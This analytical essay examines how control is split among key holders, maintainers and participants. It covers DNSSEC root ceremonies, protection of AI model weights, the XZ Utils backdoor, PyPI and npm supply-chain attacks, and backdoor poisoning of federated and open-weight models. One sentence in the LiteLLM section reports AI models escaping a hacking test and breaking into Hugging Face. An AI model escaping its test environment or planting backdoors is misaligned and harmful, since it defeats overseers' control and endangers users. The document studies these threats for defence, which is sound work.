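Backups can also undo the division of control. If a volunteer loses a key and the election fails, Benaloh and colleagues expect the public to blame the organizer more than the volunteer. The organizer therefore has a strong incentive to keep copies of everyone's keys, even if it has no wish to read the votes. If it did keep copies, an attacker would need to capture only the organizer.

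Something close to this happened in Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, in an election with 113 ballots. The trustees were ordinary citizens who were given devices with the software already installed. Afterwards, the election administrator locked the devices in safes. Each device required its trustee's fingerprint, but the organizers had also copied the keys to thumb drives in case a device failed, and put the drives in the same safe. Benaloh and colleagues concluded that the trustees' real impact "seems minimal".

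In Switzerland's internet voting system, Swiss Post keeps four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in one operating system shouldn't expose all of them. But the teams that run these machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post, so its management may be able to overrule them all. The cantons that organize the elections also create their own keys, which probably do more to prevent capture, unless the cantons depend on Swiss Post for their software.

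### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A forged answer can send someone to an impostor's website. An extension called DNSSEC lets computers check answers by following a chain of signatures. The root key is at the top of the chain, with separate keys below it for .org and for the names under .org. Every machine that makes these checks needs a stored copy or fingerprint of the root key, as the domain registry operator Verisign explained on CircleID (2017). Someone who captured the root key and could also intercept internet traffic could pass off false answers as genuine.

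The nonprofit ICANN manages the key through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). It keeps the key at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key. About four times a year, people gather at one of the sites for a ceremony in which a module signs the working keys for the coming months.

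Several of the people present are volunteers from outside ICANN, known as Trusted Community Representatives. Each site has seven, each with a physical key to a deposit box containing smart cards, and three of them must take part to activate the module. Seven other representatives hold shares of the key that unlocks encrypted backups, and restoring a backup takes five of those shares. The higher threshold makes sense because restoring a backup creates another working copy of the root key and should rarely be necessary. The representatives also can't enter the site or open the safes without ICANN staff, so an attacker has to win over people in both groups.

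Everyone in the room checks each step of the key-signing ceremony while the operator streams it live. After a few hours they separate the pieces, seal them and return them to the safes (Schneier, 2020, *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*). ICANN also publishes the script. Root key holders depend on shared equipment, as Bybit's signers did, but many people would see a departure from the script.

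#### The safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo found that they could not open one of the two safes. The fault did not endanger the contents, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), but the ceremony could not go ahead. IANA considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, where it had a complete replica of the site, according to a message that its head, Kim Davies, sent to a public mailing list (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). The next day IANA briefed the community representatives and agreed on a plan with them (Davies, *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020).

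A locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). On the afternoon of February 15, local time, IANA had the safe open and was installing a new lock. It scheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC, about three days late (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*).

The delay did no harm because ICANN normally signs about a quarter ahead. On that schedule, the existing signatures would have lasted until about the start of April, so the staff had about seven weeks to open the safe or travel to Virginia. The repair also shows that a skilled person with tools and two undisturbed days can get through a government-grade lock, so the safe mainly makes a break-in slow and noticeable.

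#### The holders who could not travel

Two months later the equipment worked, but the pandemic kept the holders at home. A 3-of-7 threshold allows for four absences, which is enough if people fall ill or miss flights independently. But travel restrictions affected nearly everyone at once, so the spare holders did not help.

DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July 2020 without another ceremony, according to Domain Incite (2020). ICANN moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California and allowed only minimum staff into the room. Four community representatives sent their deposit-box keys to staff who stood in for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The ceremony covered nine months instead of three so ICANN would not have to repeat it soon.

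For that ceremony, one organization's staff controlled the building, the safes and enough keys to activate the module. The formal threshold was the same, but most of the independence it relied on was gone. The remaining safeguard was publicity. ICANN's board had approved the plan, and the operator announced the script and a live stream in advance (Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*). This was probably the best choice available, and there is no known misuse. But anyone designing a threshold scheme should decide beforehand who can lend out a key and for how long, because people make such exceptions under pressure.

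Replacing the root key is slower still. ICANN planned the first replacement for October 11, 2017, but postponed it two weeks beforehand, partly because some machines might not have been ready to trust the new key. It made the change a year later. If someone stole the root key, its holders could not fix the problem alone, because operators across the internet would have to stop trusting the stolen key.

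### Two people to reach the weights

AI companies have begun to use similar rules to protect model weights. In its original safety policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards, including protections against theft of the weights, whenever a model reached certain levels of capability. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025, and the new security measures listed in its ASL-3 report included two-party authorization and limits on how fast data can leave the company's network (Anthropic).

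Two-party authorization means that an employee can't get access to the weights without a second person's approval. It was one of more than 100 controls Anthropic introduced because someone who stole the weights could use the model without the protections that apply to customers. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Drift says its attackers did work for one, so two-party approval may face stronger opponents than Anthropic mainly had in mind.

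The strength of the rule also depends on how many people can approve access. Suppose any two eligible employees can approve it together, and each independently has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control.

| Eligible employees | Attacker controls at least one | Attacker controls at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The two-party rule with 100 eligible employees is weaker than a one-person rule with 20. Companies tend to add people to such lists for convenience, so they should prune the lists regularly. The real risks may be higher than those in the table because colleagues share a login system and a help desk.

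A company can enforce two-party approval in ordinary access-control software, but an intruder who takes over that software can skip the second approval. If the company instead encrypts the stored weights and splits the decryption key among several people, an intruder who controls the storage servers still cannot decrypt the weights without enough shares of the key.

#### A model in use

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. A model's chips compute with the weights to answer a question, so the weights must be readable inside the machines that run it. Once enough holders have approved loading the model, whoever controls those machines can run it without asking the holders again, and may be able to copy it from memory. A popular model runs around the clock on thousands of chips, while the root key never leaves its module and is used to sign a few times a year.

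In principle, holders could run a model the way they produce a threshold signature, with each of them computing on shares of the weights. Each holder can add their shares of two numbers to get a share of the sum. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine, so two holders would no longer be enough. The holders have to exchange messages to get back to a line, and a large model needs billions of multiplications for every word or word fragment it produces. The communication makes running the model this way far slower than running it normally.

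Secure hardware offers a partial alternative. Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing human election trustees with secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running. The enclaves would share the key, renew their shares regularly and publish a signed record of every decryption. An AI company could similarly encrypt its weights so that only an enclave running an approved program can read them. The key holders would then control both when the weights leave storage and which program may use the model.

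This moves some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer, and Benaloh and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves have a long history of leaks through side channels such as timing. The holders would also have to approve every new version of the program that serves the model. If the company updates it daily, the holders may soon approve each version without reading it.

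## XZ Utils: an open-source project captured through its maintainer

Anyone may read a new version of open-source software before installing it, but hardly anyone does. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the right to publish XZ Utils, a file-compression program that many Linux systems include, and put a backdoor in two releases. A backdoor is hidden code that lets an attacker into a computer. Andres Freund, a software developer from outside the project, found this one 33 days after the first of those releases, because logging in to a computer had become half a second slower.

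### Many readers, one or two publishers

An open-source program's source code is public, and its license lets anyone run, copy and change it. Anyone can also propose a change to the official copy, but only the project's maintainers can add it. Often only one or two people can publish a release, the packaged version that others install. People who distrust the maintainers can start their own version, known as a fork, but they have to persuade users to switch.

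Few people use their right to review the code. According to a University of Calgary blog post, Tan and the project's founder, Lasse Collin, made 96% of the 2,657 changes in XZ Utils' history, and everyone else made the other 110. Thousands of programmers could have checked the two maintainers' work, but nobody had the job of doing so.

Many people who relied on XZ Utils had never chosen it. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, doesn't use XZ's code directly. However, Debian and several other Linux distributions (operating systems that combine thousands of packages) had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, a program that starts and stops other programs, and systemd used XZ's compression library. Anyone who could publish a new version of XZ Utils could therefore interfere with remote logins on those systems, although OpenSSH's developers had never given XZ's maintainers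 any role in their project.

The risk grows with the number of packages a program needs. Suppose a program depends on 500 packages, and each year an attacker has a 0.1% chance of gaining the right to publish each one, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker can publish at least one of them within a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. If every release needed approval from two people, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being under the attacker's control, that chance would be 0.05%.

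### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Collin designed the .xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and for years he maintained the program alone in his own time, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the case from public emails and code records, reports that Tan sent a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list in October 2021. Tan went on to send more useful work, and Collin accepted the first of it in February 2022.

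In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized for the delay and said Tan might have a bigger role in the future.

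The emails then became harsher. On June 7, Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and accused Collin of having lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do, and that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later, Ens expressed sympathy but said "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. Kumar asked why Tan couldn't add changes directly. On June 29, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

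Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. If so, these were Sybil identities, and they worked even though XZ held no votes, because so few real users wrote to the mailing list that two invented ones could pass for "the community". But Tan's actual work on the project may have mattered just as much, since Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest emails arrived.

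By the end of 2022, Tan was adding changes directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as a co-maintainer, no longer needed anyone's approval to add code. Collin published his last release before the attack in January 2023, and Tan published a first release that March, 17 months after the first email.

Tan also took over several smaller powers that made the backdoor less likely to be discovered. In March 2023, Tan arranged to receive the reports from a Google service that tests open-source programs for bugs, and later turned off part of that testing. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a place where Tan could edit it. An honest maintainer might have done any of these things. The backdoor later relied on a speed improvement that Collin himself had accepted from another newcomer, Hans Jansen.

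### The backdoor and the half-second

On February 23, 2024, Tan added the hidden code to the project, disguised as test data. Compression programs need odd and damaged files for testing, and nobody expects to be able to read them. Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day. The piece that activated the hidden code was only in the release files. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that someone who looked at the public source would have seen nothing wrong. Release files normally contain some extra material, so one more file didn't stand out.

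The backdoor was meant to let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in. To get it onto as many servers as possible, Tan urged Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new releases. Jansen returned to ask Debian to do the same, with support from more addresses that nobody had seen before.

Several people noticed problems during those weeks. Users of the Gentoo distribution reported crashes on the first day, apparently from an ordinary bug. In early March, a memory-checking tool at Red Hat reported errors caused by the backdoor. Tan gave a false explanation and, on March 9, published version 5.6.1 with an improved backdoor that no longer caused the errors. The people who had reported the problem trusted Tan to fix it.

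Freund was using a test version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were taking much more processing power than usual. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he first suspected someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ Utils, but then found the backdoor in the project's own releases. He privately alerted Debian and other distributions on March 28, and Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils the same day. He told the public on March 29. The bad releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and LWN thought Freund had probably caught them before anyone used the backdoor.

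GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on April 2. According to a statement Collin published through the Tukaani Project (2024), he had kept sole control of the project's original website and the separate copy of the source code stored there. He could therefore remove Tan and rebuild. Clean releases followed on May 29.

### Did openness work?

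Openness helped a great deal once Freund was suspicious. He could investigate without anyone's permission, and he proved that the problem came from the project itself by comparing the release with the public source. Other developers isolated the malicious code and wrote a program to detect it, and he included their work in his announcement. Users of a closed program might also have noticed the slow logins, but they would have had to ask the company to investigate, and their request might have gone to Tan.

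Linux distributions adopt software in stages, which also gave people more time to find the backdoor. Debian first puts new packages in a version called unstable, then in testing, and only later in the stable version that most servers use. This works like a timelock, because people who run the early versions can find problems before they reach everyone else. The delay may be why Tan and Jansen put so much effort into speeding up adoption.

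But openness had not led anyone to review the releases. For a month, anyone could have found the mismatch between the release files and the source, but Freund discovered the backdoor only because it was slow. A faster one might have reached the distributions' stable versions. Freund wrote that "luckily" few distributions had fully adopted the releases. Other backdoors may have gone unnoticed, so the known cases probably make discovery look easier than it is.

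The attack might have failed even if Freund had not found the backdoor. On March 5, systemd's developers accepted a change that stopped systemd from loading XZ's library automatically. Once distributions adopted the change, the backdoor would apparently have been useless against logins. The developers were only trying to reduce the number of packages systemd depended on, but removing unnecessary dependencies can also protect users from attacks that nobody has found yet.

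I think the luck reading is more accurate about prevention, and the openness reading about recovery. Anyone could read the code, but that didn't stop Tan from capturing the project, because the attack required deceiving only one person. Because outsiders could also inspect and copy the code, they were then able to expose Tan and return to a clean version within a day.

### LiteLLM: two and a half hours

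AI developers depend on packages like these too. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of these versions. Automated systems that fetch a new copy each time they run probably made many of these downloads, so there were likely fewer victims.

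Attackers had already compromised Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's build system used to scan software for known weaknesses. This exposed a token, a stored password for programs, that let the attackers upload files to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they apparently uploaded the bad versions directly, without changing the project's public source code. LiteLLM's maintainers had lost some of their control to a supplier, much as Bybit had through a laptop at Safe.

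LiteLLM reported that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because the bad versions were downloaded 119,000 times. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions together would have been installed only 68,000 times in 40 minutes.

Discovery again depended on a mistake by the attackers. The malware kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, where an engineer investigated with the help of an AI coding tool. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which was installed because a code editor plugin depended on it.

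FutureSearch reported the problem to PyPI, and a public warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Someone using the owner's account closed the warning, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. This might have worked if the page had been the only place to report the attack, but PyPI received 13 reports through its own system and blocked the downloads. The project's captured accounts could not prevent PyPI from doing so.

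An earlier attack took longer to stop. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used package for recognizing objects in images. They compromised the project's automated build process, then its publishing token, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The malicious versions mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers and were available for more than 12 hours, as Schulz, Tracey and colleagues found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024).

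Open models also share a distribution point, Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them. In July 2026, an intruder reached internal datasets and credentials there, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

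### Safer releases

#### A second approver

The most direct remedy is to require two people to approve each release. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, has introduced something close to this. Since May 2026, a project can upload a new version to a waiting area, where a maintainer must approve it before anyone can install it (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). Approval requires a second login check, so a thief with only a stolen token can't complete the release. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) describes similar plans at Packagist, the main PHP registry, and an early proposal for PyPI.

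This step is optional, and the person who approves a release can be the one who uploaded it. It might have stopped the LiteLLM attackers if PyPI had offered it, but Tan could have approved Tan's own releases. A strict two-person rule would have required Collin's approval, which he might have given because he trusted Tan. Collin is also listed as having accepted a February 2024 change in which a typo disabled a security feature. He may have missed the typo, or Tan may have forged his name.

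Many projects have only one maintainer, so a two-person rule would force them to find another. Kumar and Ens were demanding another maintainer for XZ, and Tan was the obvious candidate. Under such a rule, Tan still could not have published without Collin, but nobody could have published even an urgent fix while Collin was unavailable. A distribution or foundation could provide a paid second reviewer, so that a tired maintainer would not have to choose between volunteers they have never met.

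#### Rebuilding from public source

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code gets exactly the same file. Independent people can then rebuild each release and raise an alarm if their copy differs. This would have been a strong defense against the LiteLLM attack, because the bad versions did not match any public source. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier releases with their source and found they all matched. This comparison is more useful before users install a release.

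At XZ, the same check would have revealed the extra piece in the release files if the legitimate extra files had also been reproducible. The operating systems Arch Linux and Haiku responded to the attack by building XZ directly from the public source. This closes the gap that Tan used, but a maintainer can still put malicious code in the source itself, and someone then has to read the source to find it. One of Tan's first contributions was a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

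#### Verified build systems

Under trusted publishing, a registry accepts a release from a build system that the maintainers have registered in advance. The build system gets a pass that expires quickly, so there is no long-lived token to steal. The registry can also publish an attestation, a signed record of the source and build system that produced each file. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the attack. PyPI had required two-factor login for every account since January 2024, but this didn't prevent the attack because a token lets a program upload without a person logging in.

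Adoption is growing but far from complete. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and that it accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads. Its monthly share had passed 25% by October. Only 17% of the year's uploads had attestations. A developer who checked the 50 most-downloaded npm packages in April 2026 found attestations for six, two of which came from the same release system (*I audited the top 50 npm packages*, 2026). The major registries offer these measures, which the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) describes as becoming standard, but most of the popular packages in the npm audit had no attestations.

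An attack in May 2026 also showed the limits of this approach. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. They took over TanStack's legitimate build system while it was running, so they didn't need a maintainer's password. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* adds that the malware could reportedly produce valid attestations. An attestation identifies the build system that made a file, but doesn't show whether anyone had tampered with that system.

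According to devtake's summary of the project's own review, a stolen credential from any of TanStack's seven maintainers would also have been enough. TanStack responded by letting fewer people publish, since each extra maintainer gave attackers another target.

#### Waiting before installing

Users can protect themselves by waiting, say, three days before installing a new version. PyPI recommends this and points out that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest. A three-day wait would have protected all those users, since PyPI blocked the bad versions within three hours. It would not have helped against XZ's backdoor, which went unnoticed for a month.

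OpenAI had begun to introduce such a delay when the TanStack attack happened, but two employees' computers did not have it yet, and the malware infected both. The attackers obtained some credentials from the company's source code, and OpenAI had to replace the certificates that identify its apps as genuine (OpenAI, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, 2026). The company found no sign that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software.

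Waiting to install new versions works only if someone checks them in the meantime. If everyone had waited three days to install LiteLLM, no computer at FutureSearch would have crashed. Security researchers scan new packages without installing them, and in 2025 PyPI dealt with 92% of malware reports within a day and all of them within four days. But those times are measured from when someone files a report. PyPI also has only one full-time safety engineer, who works with volunteers, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026). So a registry used by most of the AI industry depends on a very small group to stop a bad release.

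Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so users need an exception for them. An attacker who can pass off a bad release as a fix may then avoid the delay. AI could make it practical to examine every release before the wait ends, including those of packages that no volunteer has time to read. The registries would need to use different models, though, so that they are less likely to all miss the same attack.

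### A model is harder to inspect than a program

Open-weight AI models divide power in the same way, since anyone may copy them but usually only one organization can publish the official version. Suppose someone like Tan gained the right to publish a popular model and trained it to behave badly whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. Anyone could download the model, but they probably wouldn't find the change, since nobody can read weights the way they read source code.

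Rebuilding the model would be much harder than rebuilding XZ. A large training run can cost many millions of dollars, and developers often don't publish the data. Even with the same data and code, small differences in how chips do the arithmetic can produce different weights. Users could instead ask for a signed record of the training run, but that record would have the same weakness as TanStack's attestations if an attacker controlled the training machines.

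Freund found the XZ backdoor because it made the computer do extra work, which slowed down logins. Altering a model's weights would also remove this clue, because the model would do the same number of calculations as before and answer just as quickly.

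## Federated learning: when any participant can change the model

An open-weight model usually has one official publisher, but some models have thousands of contributors during training. In federated learning, many phones, hospitals or companies improve one shared model. Each participant works out changes to the model from its own private data and sends in only the changes. Every participant can therefore influence the model, and nobody else can see how that participant arrived at its changes.

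### Averaging the copies

Google researchers proposed the method for data such as messages and photos, which many people would not want to upload. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called their algorithm federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains its copy on its own data and returns the result. The server then combines the copies by calculating, for every number in the model,

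w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

where w_k is the number in participant k's copy, n_k is how many training examples participant k has, and n is the total for all K participants. If one phone has 300 examples and returns 2, and another has 100 and returns 6, the new value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The difference between a participant's copy and the model it received is its update, and the server can average the updates instead with the same result.

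Averaging works because all the copies in a round start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a poor result when the two had started from different random numbers, but gave a model better than either when they had started from the same ones.

Companies have used federated learning for years. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists next-word suggestions in Google's keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk predictions at WeBank, a Chinese bank.

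A single server still selects the participants, sets the rule for combining their updates, and determines which model everyone receives. Anyone who captures the server doesn't need to corrupt the participants. Federated learning therefore protects people's data better than it protects control of the model, and it gives an attacker thousands of additional ways to influence the result.

### One participant's backdoor

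Suppose ten participants with equal amounts of data each send an update for one number in the model. Nine send 1 and the tenth sends 100. The average is 10.9, more than ten times what the other nine sent. The median, the middle value when the updates are in order, is still 1.

Giving participants different weights doesn't solve this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server adds up the updates with fixed nonzero weights, a single Byzantine participant can make the total any value it chooses. The proof makes the strong assumption that this participant knows what the others will send, but even without that knowledge, a participant can ruin an average by sending a huge number.

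A ruined model is easy to notice, and its owner can go back to an earlier version. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that a participant could instead add a backdoor, which is less obvious because the shared model works normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. They simulated two standard tasks, recognizing objects in small photos and predicting the next word in Reddit posts. A backdoored model might classify cars with a racing stripe as birds, or complete certain sentences with a particular word. Ordinary users would trigger the backdoor themselves, using photos and sentences that nobody had tampered with.

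In model poisoning, the attacker controls what a participant sends to the server. One malicious participant, selected in one round, was enough to make the shared model give the attacker's answer on all of the targeted inputs. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them got the model to predict the chosen word half the time. An attacker limited to data poisoning, which means tampering only with participants' training data, needed 400 participants for the same result.

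Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for at least one round. That standard is generous, but it makes some sense for a security problem because a company might release the model from that round. The backdoors usually lasted for many rounds.

### Ignoring the extremes

The server can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates, an approach called robust aggregation. One such rule takes the median of the participants' values for each number in the model. If fewer than half the participants are malicious, each median stays within the range of honest values. But the medians of a model's millions of numbers can form a combination that no participant proposed.

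Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum, a rule that picks one participant's whole update. To tolerate up to f malicious participants out of n, the server applies the rule as follows.

1. For each update, it measures the distance to every other update.
2. It squares the n − f − 2 shortest of these distances and adds them up to get the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

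With ten participants and f = 1, each update's score depends on its seven nearest neighbors. An update of 1 has at least seven neighbors that are also 1, so its score is 0. The update of 100 scores 7 × 99², or 68,607, so Krum doesn't choose it. Krum ignores the most distant updates because, if it added up the distances to all of them, two or more malicious participants could work together to get one of their own updates chosen.

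The guarantee holds only if 2f + 2 is less than n, so a group of ten can tolerate three malicious participants and a group of 100 can tolerate 48. This limit is looser than the one-third limit for Byzantine participants who must reach agreement by exchanging messages, because here a server that everyone trusts makes the choice.

Krum does not guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction, so the model keeps improving at its task, but a model can improve at its task while also learning a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that such rules protect convergence rather than integrity, and in their tests Krum made the backdoor attack more effective.

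### Honest participants who differ

Krum also assumes that honest updates resemble one another. In the proof, they are independent random samples from the same distribution, scattered only slightly around the ideal update. With ten participants, the typical distance between an honest update and the ideal one has to be less than about a fifth of the ideal update's size if one participant is malicious, and less than about a ninth if three are. Participants can reduce random scatter by using more examples for each update, but this doesn't help if their data come from different distributions.

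Participants in federated learning nearly always have different data. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of the problem, because one person's phone contains messages and photos that don't represent everybody's. Suppose there are ten honest participants, of whom seven write in one language and send updates of 1, while three write in another and send updates of 5. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

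| Rule | Nine send 1, one attacker sends 100 | All honest: seven send 1, three send 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Average, with each update capped at 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 |

The median and Krum stop the attacker completely, but they also ignore the three people who write in another language, because the distance between updates doesn't distinguish an unusual person from a malicious one.

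These rules can greatly reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on a photo-recognition task with 1,000 simulated participants whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%. Much of Krum's loss therefore probably came from using a single participant's update and discarding the rest.

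Differences between honest participants also give an attacker somewhere to hide. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly modified Krum that holds whenever fewer than half the participants are malicious. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most

6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. For ten participants, the multiplier is 6.75 with one malicious participant and 18 with four. If all the honest participants send the same update, the bound is zero and the malicious ones can achieve nothing. If honest updates vary widely, a harmful update may fit comfortably within the bound.

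Later researchers found ways to defeat several of these rules. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proved that under certain conditions both the median and Krum can move a model in the wrong direction, although its analysis assumes the attackers know everything about the honest participants' updates. *XFED* (2026) cites several more studies in which malicious updates got past robust rules.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

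Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, replied that most of this research describes attackers who don't exist. Attack studies commonly assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, and defense studies assumed up to 50%. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost more than $6 billion.

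The paper considers 0.1% of participants a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. It then measures how much attacks of those sizes could damage a model when the server uses plain averaging with no defense.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning by 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
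| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Earlier papers had claimed that one malicious participant could stop such a model from learning at all, so these losses are much smaller than expected. Still, a loss of nine or ten points to one participant in 10,000 is not small. (Later in the paper, the losses on handwriting are only 2 to 5 points.) Simple defenses removed nearly all the damage, which is more reassuring. With norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a maximum size, or with either of two more complicated rules, attacks caused losses of less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious. Norm bounding also takes about as little computation as averaging, while the computation Krum requires grows with the square of the number of participants.

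Random selection explains much of this robustness. If 0.01% of participants are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, only 0.5% of rounds include a malicious participant. But the paper also mentions production systems that select up to 5,000 participants per round, and at that size 39% of rounds would include at least one. A large system without any defense could therefore be more vulnerable than the simulated systems, which selected at most 50.

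*XFED* disputes the assumption that attackers can control so few devices. It argues that malware, a flaw in a widely used app or a corrupted software update could give one attacker control of a significant share of the participants at once. Such a correlated failure is easy to imagine after the LiteLLM attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They thought an attacker who controlled a tenth or more of the participants would most likely be an insider at the company that makes the app, who could probably also control the server.

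#### Backdoors in a more realistic test

The biggest gap in the reply is that Shejwalkar and colleagues covered only attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy and deliberately left out backdoors. In the earlier word-prediction test, eight of the 80,000 participants were malicious, or 0.01%, which is the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, did include backdoors. They tested attacks from earlier papers on images, text and tables. They made 1% to 10% of participants malicious, selected participants at random, and included devices and connections of varying quality. They agreed that idealized studies often overstate the danger. Many attacks became unstable or worked on only some datasets, and several lost their effect or noticeably harmed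 the model's normal performance.

Many earlier attacks assumed that malicious participants would take part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated how unlikely this is when the server selects 10 of 100 participants at random. An attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain that the server will select at least four malicious participants in a given round.

Chen and colleagues judged a backdoor by its average success over the last tenth of training, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues accepted success in a single round. Chen's stricter measure suits a model that participants keep updating. A company that releases one fixed version has to check whether the backdoor works in that version, because an unstable backdoor may or may not.

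Few federated learning systems seem ready for even a modest attack. Chen and colleagues listed the defenses in 14 platforms, nine of them from industry, and found that 11 had no protection against poisoning. Most platforms combine participants' updates by plain averaging because it is simple and fast.

### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

Even a platform that wants to inspect updates may have promised not to, because an update can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues noted that an update to a very simple language model can show exactly which words someone typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observed that the server needs only the sum of the updates, not each person's update. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to give the server only that sum.

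Suppose three phones have updates of 1, 2 and 5, and each pair secretly agrees on a random number. The first and second phones choose 40, the first and third choose 7, and the second and third choose 13. In each pair, one phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

- The first phone sends 1 + 40 + 7 = 48.
- The second sends 2 − 40 + 13 = −25.
- The third sends 5 − 7 − 13 = −15.

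The three messages look random, but they add up to 8, the same as 1 + 2 + 5, because every secret number cancels out. Real systems use much larger numbers and need extra steps in case a phone loses its connection halfway.

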